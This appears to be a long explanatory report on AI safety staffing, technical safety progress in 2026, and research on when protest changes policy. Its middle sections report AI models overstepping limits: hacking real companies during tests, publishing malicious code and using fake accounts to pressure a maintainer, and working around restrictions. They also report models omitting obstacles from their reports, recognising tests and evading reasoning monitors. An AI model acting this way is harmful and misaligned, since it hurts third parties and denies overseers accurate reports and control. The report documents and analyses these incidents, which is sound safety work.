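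On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. By McAleese's figures, those companies employ about 90 of the roughly 600 full-time-equivalent technical AI safety staff. If all 90 moved to outside organisations, the total would stay the same. But many of them would be the experienced researchers those organisations can't find, and each could supervise several juniors who are now waiting for a place.

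They would also leave behind work that nobody can do from outside. Teichman's interviewees distinguished between testing new safety ideas and building them into products. Building them in means making a model less likely to give harmful answers without making it worse at coding or following instructions, which requires access to the company's own systems. A company that lost these people might hire replacements who care less about safety, or not replace them. Whether Bengio's advice would increase the field's useful capacity depends on how much influence safety staff have inside the companies, which outsiders can hardly judge.

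### More people, but doing what?

Headcount is only a rough measure of effort, and it doesn't measure progress. In the discussion of McAleese's count, one commenter noted that the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people, while Isaac Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone. AI tools are also changing how much work one person can do, so 600 researchers in 2026 may run far more experiments than 600 did in 2025.

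People in the field disagree about whether its recruits are working on the right things. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, several commenters argued about the quality of MATS fellows and mentors without disputing the number of fellows. One critic said the typical fellow had got worse over the last few cohorts, and that half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd replied that fellows' technical ability had consistently risen, judging by mentors' ratings and test scores. Someone who had attended two cohorts four rounds apart thought the critic was partly right, but said most fellows were very concerned about extinction. Another commenter accused MATS of choosing mentors who work on "useless but easy problems", but also called it the best-run organisation he had come across.

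Recruitment can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Another commenter helped with recruiting workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, between 2018 and 2020. His clearest effect was on a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left intending to work on it. A few months later, that participant quit their job and joined OpenAI to help make its models more capable.

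## Has technical safety work kept pace with AI systems?

Technical safety work has made real progress since 2023, but it has probably not kept pace with AI systems. The length of software tasks that AI can complete is growing about tenfold a year. Newer models misbehave less in some tests, and developers contain them better. But in 2026 models from four companies broke into real computers, and good scores on safety tests are weaker evidence of safety than they used to be because models increasingly recognise the tests.

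### How fast is capability growing?

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the evaluator METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Under METR's earlier trend, it doubled about every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

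METR starts by timing people, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of two hours and eight hours give four. Each model then makes six attempts at every task. Success gets rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results:

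p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person just under seven hours.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do every 27-hour job. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers a computer can check, and the people it times know as little about the task as a new hire would. Models do worse on messier work.

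The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the same error applied to the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

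Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such measurements greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He compared horizons projected from test scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times the figure for OpenAI and 41 times the figure for Google. This gap is a serious objection to forecasts that AI will soon do a year's research unaided. If he is right, safety researchers have more time than the charts suggest.

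There is less reason for reassurance about hacking, which is much closer to METR's tasks than to ordinary office work because it is easy to check automatically whether a model has broken into a computer. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up.

AI may also speed up model building more than safety work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing such tests is a large part of technical safety work. The same article describes a METR study suggesting that AI might have doubled the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, where much of the work is writing code.

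### What has improved?

OpenAI reported in November that its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. They scored about the same on most of its other alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

A serious failure led to the most detailed comparison of Claude models. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, with its safeguards against hacking switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).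 In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that this caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode with a simulator in place of the internet. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in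 3 of 25 samples.

Five of the other six models in that comparison also attacked frequently while saying, when questioned, that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, a newer model called Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack in any of the transcripts the researchers analysed.

Anthropic reported a smaller improvement when it built its own replica of a similar incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a big drop within months, but if people put the newer models in such situations nearly three times as often, the number of harmful actions would be the same.

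In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Developers have also got better at containing models that misbehave. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI now halts a process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert was false. When OpenAI replayed a few internal cases in which a model had misbehaved, its new monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour seen in its own earlier incidents.

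Containment can prevent a model's attack from reaching anyone, though it doesn't make the model less likely to attempt one. It is probably the clearest gain of 2026, because isolating a test from the internet works even if no one understands why the model misbehaves. It is less useful for models that customers want to connect to the internet.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which UK AISI defines as structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. A developer that relies only on tests may release a model because nobody found a problem. A safety case requires the developer to explain why the model is safe and give its evidence, both of which outsiders can challenge. UK AISI was sketching safety cases for advanced AI in 2024, so companies have taken some time to adopt them. Safety cases depend on the quality of the tests that supply their evidence.

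Some of those tests have given encouraging results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025*, METR called its assessment of GPT-5 a big step forward in judging the risk of losing control of a model. METR used another AI system to read GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be hiding its abilities.

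### The break-ins of 2026

Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's Claude broke into real companies during tests that summer. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found a fourth in August, then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

In all four incidents, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left it connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An unreleased research model stopped once it identified its target as real, but in most reruns it carried on.

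These runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the ability to do long tasks was part of the danger. A model that lost track of its task after an hour probably would not have published a package, waited for someone to install it and exploited the result.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that everything around them was simulated. It later concluded instead that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same pattern in their replays. For example, when Mythos 5 noticed that a software project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, even though human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file.

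This kind of reasoning can also mislead the systems meant to catch it. One of Anthropic's monitors checks a model's written reasoning afterwards for sabotage and recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the targets were simulated.

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company during a test, as CNN reported. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

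Anthropic reported on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The actions happened during both tests and internal use, and in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. According to Fortune, one model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

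Several facts limit what these cases show. The hacking exercises told models to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that the models had goals beyond the exercise or were trying to evade oversight. The incidents were also rare, with the first three involving six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic initially reviewed. But in UK AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 acted against real targets in about one run in five. Misbehaviour can therefore be rare on average but common in some situations, and developers may not know which ones until something goes wrong.

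This happened at Anthropic, whose pre-release tests had not detected misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

### Models that recognise tests

A safety test is useful only if a model behaves in it roughly as it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions about each one, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally.

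The researchers' score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest in its family. These scores show what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted.

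Some do it unprompted as well. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, found that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give any alignment assessment for a similar reason.

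A model can look safer or more dangerous than it is when it recognises a test. It may behave well if it takes the situation for an alignment check, or attack people if it takes them to be imaginary and so impossible to hurt. Mythos 5 often gave the second reason, but it was wrong about the maintainer, who was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation.

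This makes it hard to know why newer Claude models attack less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains it. Anthropic has some direct evidence for training. When it added more alignment exercises to a model's training, the model reasoned with less bias on a separate test. But Järviniemi and colleagues read Opus 5.5's reasoning and found it more alert to the possibility of an alignment test. It generally didn't attack when it suspected one.

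Both explanations could be partly right. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. If that holds for Opus 5.5, most of its improvement is real. A better check would be to suppress a model's recognition of tests and see whether it still behaves well. In 2025, Hua and colleagues did this by adjusting the internal activity of a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. Outsiders can't do this with a model they can reach only through a company's website.

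### Why is progress hard to score?

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, measured safety at all. For their study, *Safetywashing*, they ran dozens of language models on common tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to combine each model's results into a single capability score that captured as much of the difference between models as possible. Finally, they calculated how closely models' scores on each safety benchmark correlated with their capability scores.

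Scores on several popular safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, closely tracked models' general capabilities. A company could improve its scores on these just by building a more capable model, then present the improvement as safety research, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". Other benchmarks did not follow this pattern, and more capable models did worse on one that penalised dangerous knowledge about weapons.

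A safety improvement can still be useful when it correlates closely with capability. A model that gives fewer false answers is safer for someone asking about a medicine, whatever the reason. But improvements that come automatically with capability don't require a safety field, so they are weak evidence of whether that field is keeping up.

Since then, evaluators have put more effort into observing models during long simulated tasks. These tests at least partly avoid the problem Ren and colleagues identified, because a more capable model doesn't automatically do better. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was more capable than OpenAI's earlier models but attacked more often. The problem may return, however, if more capable models are better at recognizing tests and behave well when they recognize one. Their safety scores would then rise with capability even if their conduct in real use stayed the same.

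Another difficulty is that developers add tests after each failure. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a broken capture-the-flag exercise like the ones that went wrong. Future models will probably do well on it, which will be welcome, but good results will show only that Anthropic has dealt with a failure it already knows about.

Measurements of capability also have problems. In January 2026 METR more than doubled its number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), but in May it warned that its tasks still couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. UK AISI also found that a model's measured ability depends on how much computing power evaluators let it use, so an evaluator who allows only a little could underestimate the danger.

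Evaluators can't always publish what they learn. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, and publishing such details might well make the race worse, but the redactions leave everyone else unable to check the conclusions.

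### Outside assessments

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published an edition of its AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, got a D or D-. No company got better than a D for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI that is more capable than people.

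The best grade rose from a C in the first edition to a C+ a year later, but the index relies heavily on what companies publish about their policies and tests, so a company can raise its grade by disclosing more. A company with good but secret safeguards may also get a lower grade than it deserves. The December grades predate the 2026 break-ins.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, gave no grades. It described a gap between test results and real-world behaviour, and it discussed loss of control, for which the evidence had come largely from laboratory studies and theory. The break-ins that summer made both concerns much more concrete because they affected real companies and their data. They were still nowhere near the catastrophes that some campaigners fear, and people could still switch the models off.

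### Can any of the gains be traced to public pressure?

Security problems are a more obvious cause of most of the technical improvements than protest is. Anthropic changed its monitoring, its test environments and its rules for outside testing partners after the break-ins, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI also tied its pauses to specific security problems. Both companies would have had strong commercial reasons to make these repairs even without the protests.

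In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the European rules. Campaigners helped pass SB 53, so they can claim some credit for the explanation. But OpenAI said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of how it manages severe risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new document mostly made existing practices easier for officials to check.

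UK AISI is a better case for public pressure, since the open letters of 2023 may have helped bring it about. It has produced some of the most useful evidence on how models behave, and it and its partners have put together £27 million for 60 alignment research projects. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its own systems, and a week later the institute disclosed what the models had done in its *Incident Report*. Without the institute, the public would probably know much less about what Mythos 5 does when it is losing an exercise, though the institute's decision to leave the internet on exposed a real maintainer to the model.

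## When has activism in other causes changed policy, and when has it backfired?

Activism on AI risk is less than four years old, too young to show what it might eventually achieve. Among older movements, a few very large ones have shifted elections by a percentage point or two, and some influenced policy years after their biggest marches. Many others had no effect that researchers could detect, and violence by protesters has tended to help their opponents.

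### Rain on the Tea Party

Protests tend to draw crowds where many people already agree with them, so it is hard to tell whether a protest changed anything. A county with a huge conservative rally would probably have voted for conservatives anyway. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used the weather to get round this problem in a study of the Tea Party, an American movement against taxes and government spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people joined Tea Party rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, the day tax returns were due.

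Rain kept some people at home. The researchers compared counties where at least a tenth of an inch fell that day with counties that were just as likely to get rain in April but stayed dry. Nobody could choose the weather, so any later political differences should come from the size of the rallies. In the November 2010 House elections, the share of the population that voted Republican was 1.04 percentage points higher in the dry counties, compared with an average share of about 15%.

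To get the effect of each protester, they divided one difference by another:

extra votes per protester = (extra Republican votes in dry counties) / (extra protesters in dry counties)

The estimate was 12.6 extra Republican votes per additional protester, which implies that dry weather raised attendance by about 0.08% of the population. The margin of error is wide, from about 4 votes to 21. The rough estimate for the whole country is 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes, or only about seven per protester.

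Many activists first met at the rallies, which may help explain how each person attending could add even seven votes. Dry weather in 2009 roughly doubled local turnout at the next year's rallies and raised the number of local organisers by 13%. Democratic votes hardly changed, so the rallies probably did more to get sympathisers to the polls than to convert opponents. Politicians also responded, and in 2010 members of Congress from districts that had dry weather cast about one more conservative vote than their colleagues, out of 24 that a conservative group scored.

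The statistician Andrew Gelman doubts that rainfall data can prove this much. Weather systems are large, so neighbouring counties get rain at the same time. In *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), he suggested that the 2,758 counties might amount to only 5 or 10 independent observations. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) used simulations to show that if the outcome also varies by region, standard tests can detect a nonexistent effect of rain in up to 99% of cases.

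Madestam and colleagues checked whether wet and dry regions simply had different politics by repeating their analysis with rain on other days. If the regions did differ in this way, rain on another day in April should have predicted the votes just as well. *Do protests work?* (Dickens, 2025), a critical review of such studies, reports that the team tried 627 other dates and that hardly any predicted the votes as well as 15 April. The check also suggested that the original results were slightly less certain than reported.

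Another objection is that rain can affect votes without changing the size of a crowd. Mellon (2025) reviewed 289 studies in *Rain, rain, go away* and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to weather, any of which might be the real cause. The test with other dates helps here too, because rain that changed votes through people's moods or the harvest should do so on any day. But the test can't exclude effects specific to the rallies. For instance, dry rallies got more newspaper coverage, and reporters may have skipped wet ones because of the rain itself. In that case the rallies still mattered, but the estimated number of votes per protester would be too high.

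Gelman, for his part, still thinks protests can work by drawing potential supporters into politics. His doubts are about the numbers.

### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, when the Democrats were becoming the party of civil rights. He compared counties that had a protest within 100 miles in the two years before a presidential election with similar counties. Peaceful protests were associated with a rise of 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in the Democratic share of the vote. Protests in which protesters used violence were associated with a fall of 2.2 to 5.4 points.

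These comparisons can't fully rule out that protests happened where opinion was already moving. Wasow had a stronger test of the effect of violent protests. After the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out, most of them within a week. Rain made them less likely. Using rain as the Tea Party study did, he estimated that in counties at least 90% white, a violent protest nearby lowered the Democrats' vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 points that November. Rain before the assassination, or later in April when few people were protesting, had no such relationship with the vote.

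Ordinary comparisons for the same month gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Even a small effect could have decided the election, which Richard Nixon won narrowly. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the violent protests, assuming they had cost the Democrats about two points in the affected counties. Hubert Humphrey, the Democratic candidate, won about 75% of the simulations.

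The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying this to the present, because racial tension was then near its peak for the century and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones.

Much of the effect seems to have come through newspaper coverage. Peaceful protests brought headlines about civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers, while riots brought headlines about the rioting, and voters worried more about crime. In December 1962, about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By mid-1963, after months of peaceful protest, 48% did. Campaigners on AI risk need a similar jump, since few voters treat AI as a priority. But concern about civil rights then faded almost as fast as it had risen, and the police have not given AI protesters anything like the publicity that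 violent sheriffs gave the civil rights movement.

### How often does protest work?

The Tea Party and the civil rights movement were unusual. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, studied nearly all American protests between 2017 and 2022, grouped into 14 waves on subjects such as the environment, guns, immigration and gender equality. The protests led to a lot of online activity, but all except one of the waves had effects close to zero on political attitudes and votes, and the data were good enough to rule out large effects. The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, in which more than 15 million people may have taken part.

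Dickens reached a more favourable conclusion, and put the chance that protests work in certain contexts at 90%. He had donated to PauseAI's American branch in 2024 and said he would prefer to find that protests work, but he was fairly strict about evidence. He accepted only natural experiments, in which something like the weather determines which places have protests, and found five. He excluded one, on Black Lives Matter, from his calculations because rain in the weeks before those protests began predicted the vote almost as well as rain during them.

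In two of the studies combined, protests by an extra 0.1% of the population raised the vote share of the side the protesters favoured by about 1.2 points. But researchers may not have published studies that found no effect. When Dickens added two hypothetical studies of this kind, the estimate fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant. He also noted that every protest he reviewed was large, nationwide and American, with aims not far outside the political mainstream.

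Winning votes is also easier than changing policy. Burstein and Linton (2002) reviewed articles from leading journals and found that parties, interest groups and movement organisations affected policy in only about half of the tests. *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), which covers 68 journals from 2000 to 2020, found that most often neither public opinion nor advocacy made a difference.

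Even these results may overstate how often activism succeeds, because scholars prefer to study well-known movements. Amenta and colleagues noted that most research shows the influence of the largest movements. Suppose that 10 of every 100 movements succeed, and that scholars write about 8 of the successes and 9 of the 90 failures. Readers would then see a success rate of 47% (8 of 17) when the true rate was 10%. In the discussion of *Protest movements*, a summary of research by Social Change Lab, a critic complained that the group had judged the strength of the evidence by counting the studies that supported each conclusion. TriplePundit reported that Social Change Lab's researchers nevertheless concluded that most protest movements fail.

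### Three very large movements

The biggest protests of the past half-century had very different results:

| Movement | Largest protest | What governments did | What happened to the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze | 12 June 1982: 500,000 to 1 million in New York | House passed a freeze resolution in 1983; missile treaty in 1987 | Warheads increased until 1986, then fell steeply |
| Against the Iraq war | 15 February 2003: 6 to 10 million worldwide | United States and Britain invaded on 20 March | The war went ahead |
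| Climate strikes | 20–27 September 2019: 7.6 million worldwide, by the organisers' count | European Green Deal in December 2019 | Emissions dipped in the pandemic, then reached new records |

The nuclear freeze campaign had wide public support, but it did not quickly change policy. Voters in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on a freeze in 1982 approved it. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution in favour, by 278 votes to 149, but later that month it also voted for money for a new nuclear missile, the MX. In 1984 the campaign would have looked like a failure, because President Reagan was re-elected by a landslide and the stockpiles were still growing. In December 1987 Reagan signed a treaty that removed a whole class of missiles. The campaigners can claim only part of the credit, because by then Mikhail Gorbachev was running the Soviet Union and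 wanted to spend less on weapons.

The marches against the Iraq war were even bigger, but the invasion began less than five weeks later. The American government was already moving troops to the Gulf when the marches took place. In Britain, Tony Blair could rely on Conservative votes in Parliament, so a rebellion in his own party couldn't stop him. The Turkish parliament, however, narrowly refused on 1 March to let American troops invade from Turkey, while tens of thousands of people protested in Ankara. The Turkish public overwhelmingly opposed the war and the governing party was divided, so protesters there needed to change only a few votes.

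The climate strikes are a closer parallel to AI, because the movement grew enormously while the problem got worse. According to Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026), the strikes led to huge increases in internet searches about climate change in 46 countries. They probably also made it easier for the European Union to adopt its Green Deal in late 2019, which was followed in 2021 by a law committing it to climate neutrality. But most of the world's emissions come from outside the EU. Emissions might be even higher without the strikes, but nobody has a good way to measure that.

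The same review cites a study in which American states with more frequent climate protests had lower emissions between 1990 and 2007, even after accounting for how liberal their residents were. But those states may differ in other ways, such as having less heavy industry. Climate Emergency Fund also pays for protests, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

Some effects take far longer to appear. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. Dickens describes a study by Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), who found that people in places with bad weather that day were less supportive of environmental spending in surveys from 1977 to 1993. Those places also had more birth defects in the 1980s, possibly because weaker support for environmental protection had left more pollution. Rain on the days around Earth Day predicted neither outcome. The evidence for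 the link to pollution is weak, because only carbon monoxide, of the five pollutants they checked, showed a clear effect. If the result is right, a study done in 1973 would have missed much of what Earth Day achieved.

### When AI workers protested

A small group can win without a mass movement if its opponents need its cooperation. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) examined campaigns by AI researchers and other technology workers between 2013 and 2019. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract. The same spring, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had started working with an arms company. KAIST soon promised not to develop autonomous weapons.

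Belfield's explanation is that AI specialists were scarce. Estimates of their number worldwide ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and people with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. A company that lost them could not easily replace them or keep operating with only a few staff. Their threat to leave was also credible. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general.

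Not all of these victories lasted. In 2018 Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. Years earlier, two employees had called fighting one project at a time "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

AI workers can also use their power against caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days, which is far more than any protest outside an AI company has achieved.

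Top AI talent is still scarce, as Belfield described, but he warned that this scarcity could erode as universities trained more people and companies moved from research to routine work. He did not discuss AI doing the work itself. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and an engineer whose job a model can mostly do has less leverage. Staff at companies with fast-rising valuations may also hold shares that would lose value in a slowdown. The AI company staff who signed the July 2026 letter did not threaten to stop work. AI workers probably have more leverage now than they will in a few years.

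### Extreme tactics and party politics

A movement's more extreme groups can raise or lower support for its moderate ones, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this with 2,772 people in two online experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants who read about a faction that used tactics such as destroying property became more supportive of a moderate faction in the same movement, because the moderate faction seemed less radical by comparison. Extreme demands without extreme tactics did not have this effect.

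However, in six earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme tactics such as blocking roads and vandalising buildings reduced support for the movements that used them. Both findings can be true if people can tell the factions apart. But few people could say how PauseAI, which holds legal marches, differs from Stop AI, whose members block doors. The experiments on moderate factions also give little reason to think that calls for a ban on superintelligence will make compulsory testing look moderate, since extreme demands alone didn't increase support for those factions.

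A movement can also backfire by becoming tied to one party. American climate campaigners got a major law in 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act, but no Republican in Congress voted for it. Republicans won the next election and repealed much of the law's support for clean energy in 2025. Concern about extinction from AI is already dividing along political lines, and Bernie Sanders is now one of the best-known advocates of a pause. This is a problem for campaigners who want a strong federal law, because they need Republican votes.

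### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's Discord server, a chat forum open to anyone.

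PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Posting on an open forum doesn't make someone a member, and nothing in Transformer's account suggests that the group encouraged him. But opponents can still use the connection, and Wasow's findings suggest why it could hurt, since talk about a firebomb draws attention away from whether AI companies test their models.

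Some of the public reaction to the attack was supportive. People on Instagram and Reddit, many using their real names, joked about it or asked how to contribute to the suspect's bail. In the long run, this support may harm the movement more than a backlash would if it leads another frightened young person to think violence is popular. However, online jokes are weak evidence of what most voters think.

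The attack did no obvious damage in Quinnipiac's polls, where expectations of everyday harm from AI barely changed between March and September. But those polls didn't measure what people thought of the campaigners. A single attack that injured nobody is also very different from 137 riots, and a murder might have different consequences.

Campaigners' language carries some risk. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, just over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording. Transformer argues that silence would be no safer, since political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence, and that climate campaigners have described catastrophe for decades with few attacks on oil executives. That seems plausible,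 though "AI could kill everyone within a few years" is a more urgent message than most climate campaigners have used.

### Which conditions does AI activism meet?

Protest has the best chance of changing policy when the public already agrees with it. Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* concludes that the effect of protest depends heavily on current public opinion and on political structures. Most Americans support independent safety standards for AI, so campaigners who ask for those have public opinion on their side. They have much less public support if they ask for a halt. The political structure is unfavorable to them in Washington and has been more favorable in California.

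They have also stayed overwhelmingly peaceful, and they have allies among the companies' employees, whose skills are still scarce. Few movements have had such allies.

The clearest weakness of AI protests is their small size. At the Tea Party's rate of 12.6 votes per protester, the 200 people who marched in San Francisco in March would have produced about 2,500 votes. That could matter only in a very close local race, and the rate may not apply to such a small march. Most theories of how advocacy works assume that politicians act because they fear losing elections, according to Burstein's *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy*. So far, few politicians have reason to fear losing an election over AI.

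A larger movement would probably need people who care about other issues, and campaigners disagree about whether to recruit them. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that talk of extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, but jobs, children and data centres will. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a coalition would eventually drop extinction from its demands and waste the credibility of the movement's experts. Research gives both views some support. Large numbers clearly help, but academics in Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) named infighting and unclear political objectives as the most important internal threats to a movement's success. The London marches already run that risk because they make many different demands.

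Time may be the hardest condition to meet. The missile treaty came five and a half years after the rally in New York, and the effects of Earth Day were still appearing in the 1980s. ChatGPT had not been released five and a half years ago. If AI policy takes as long to change, it may come after the systems people marched about are long out of date.
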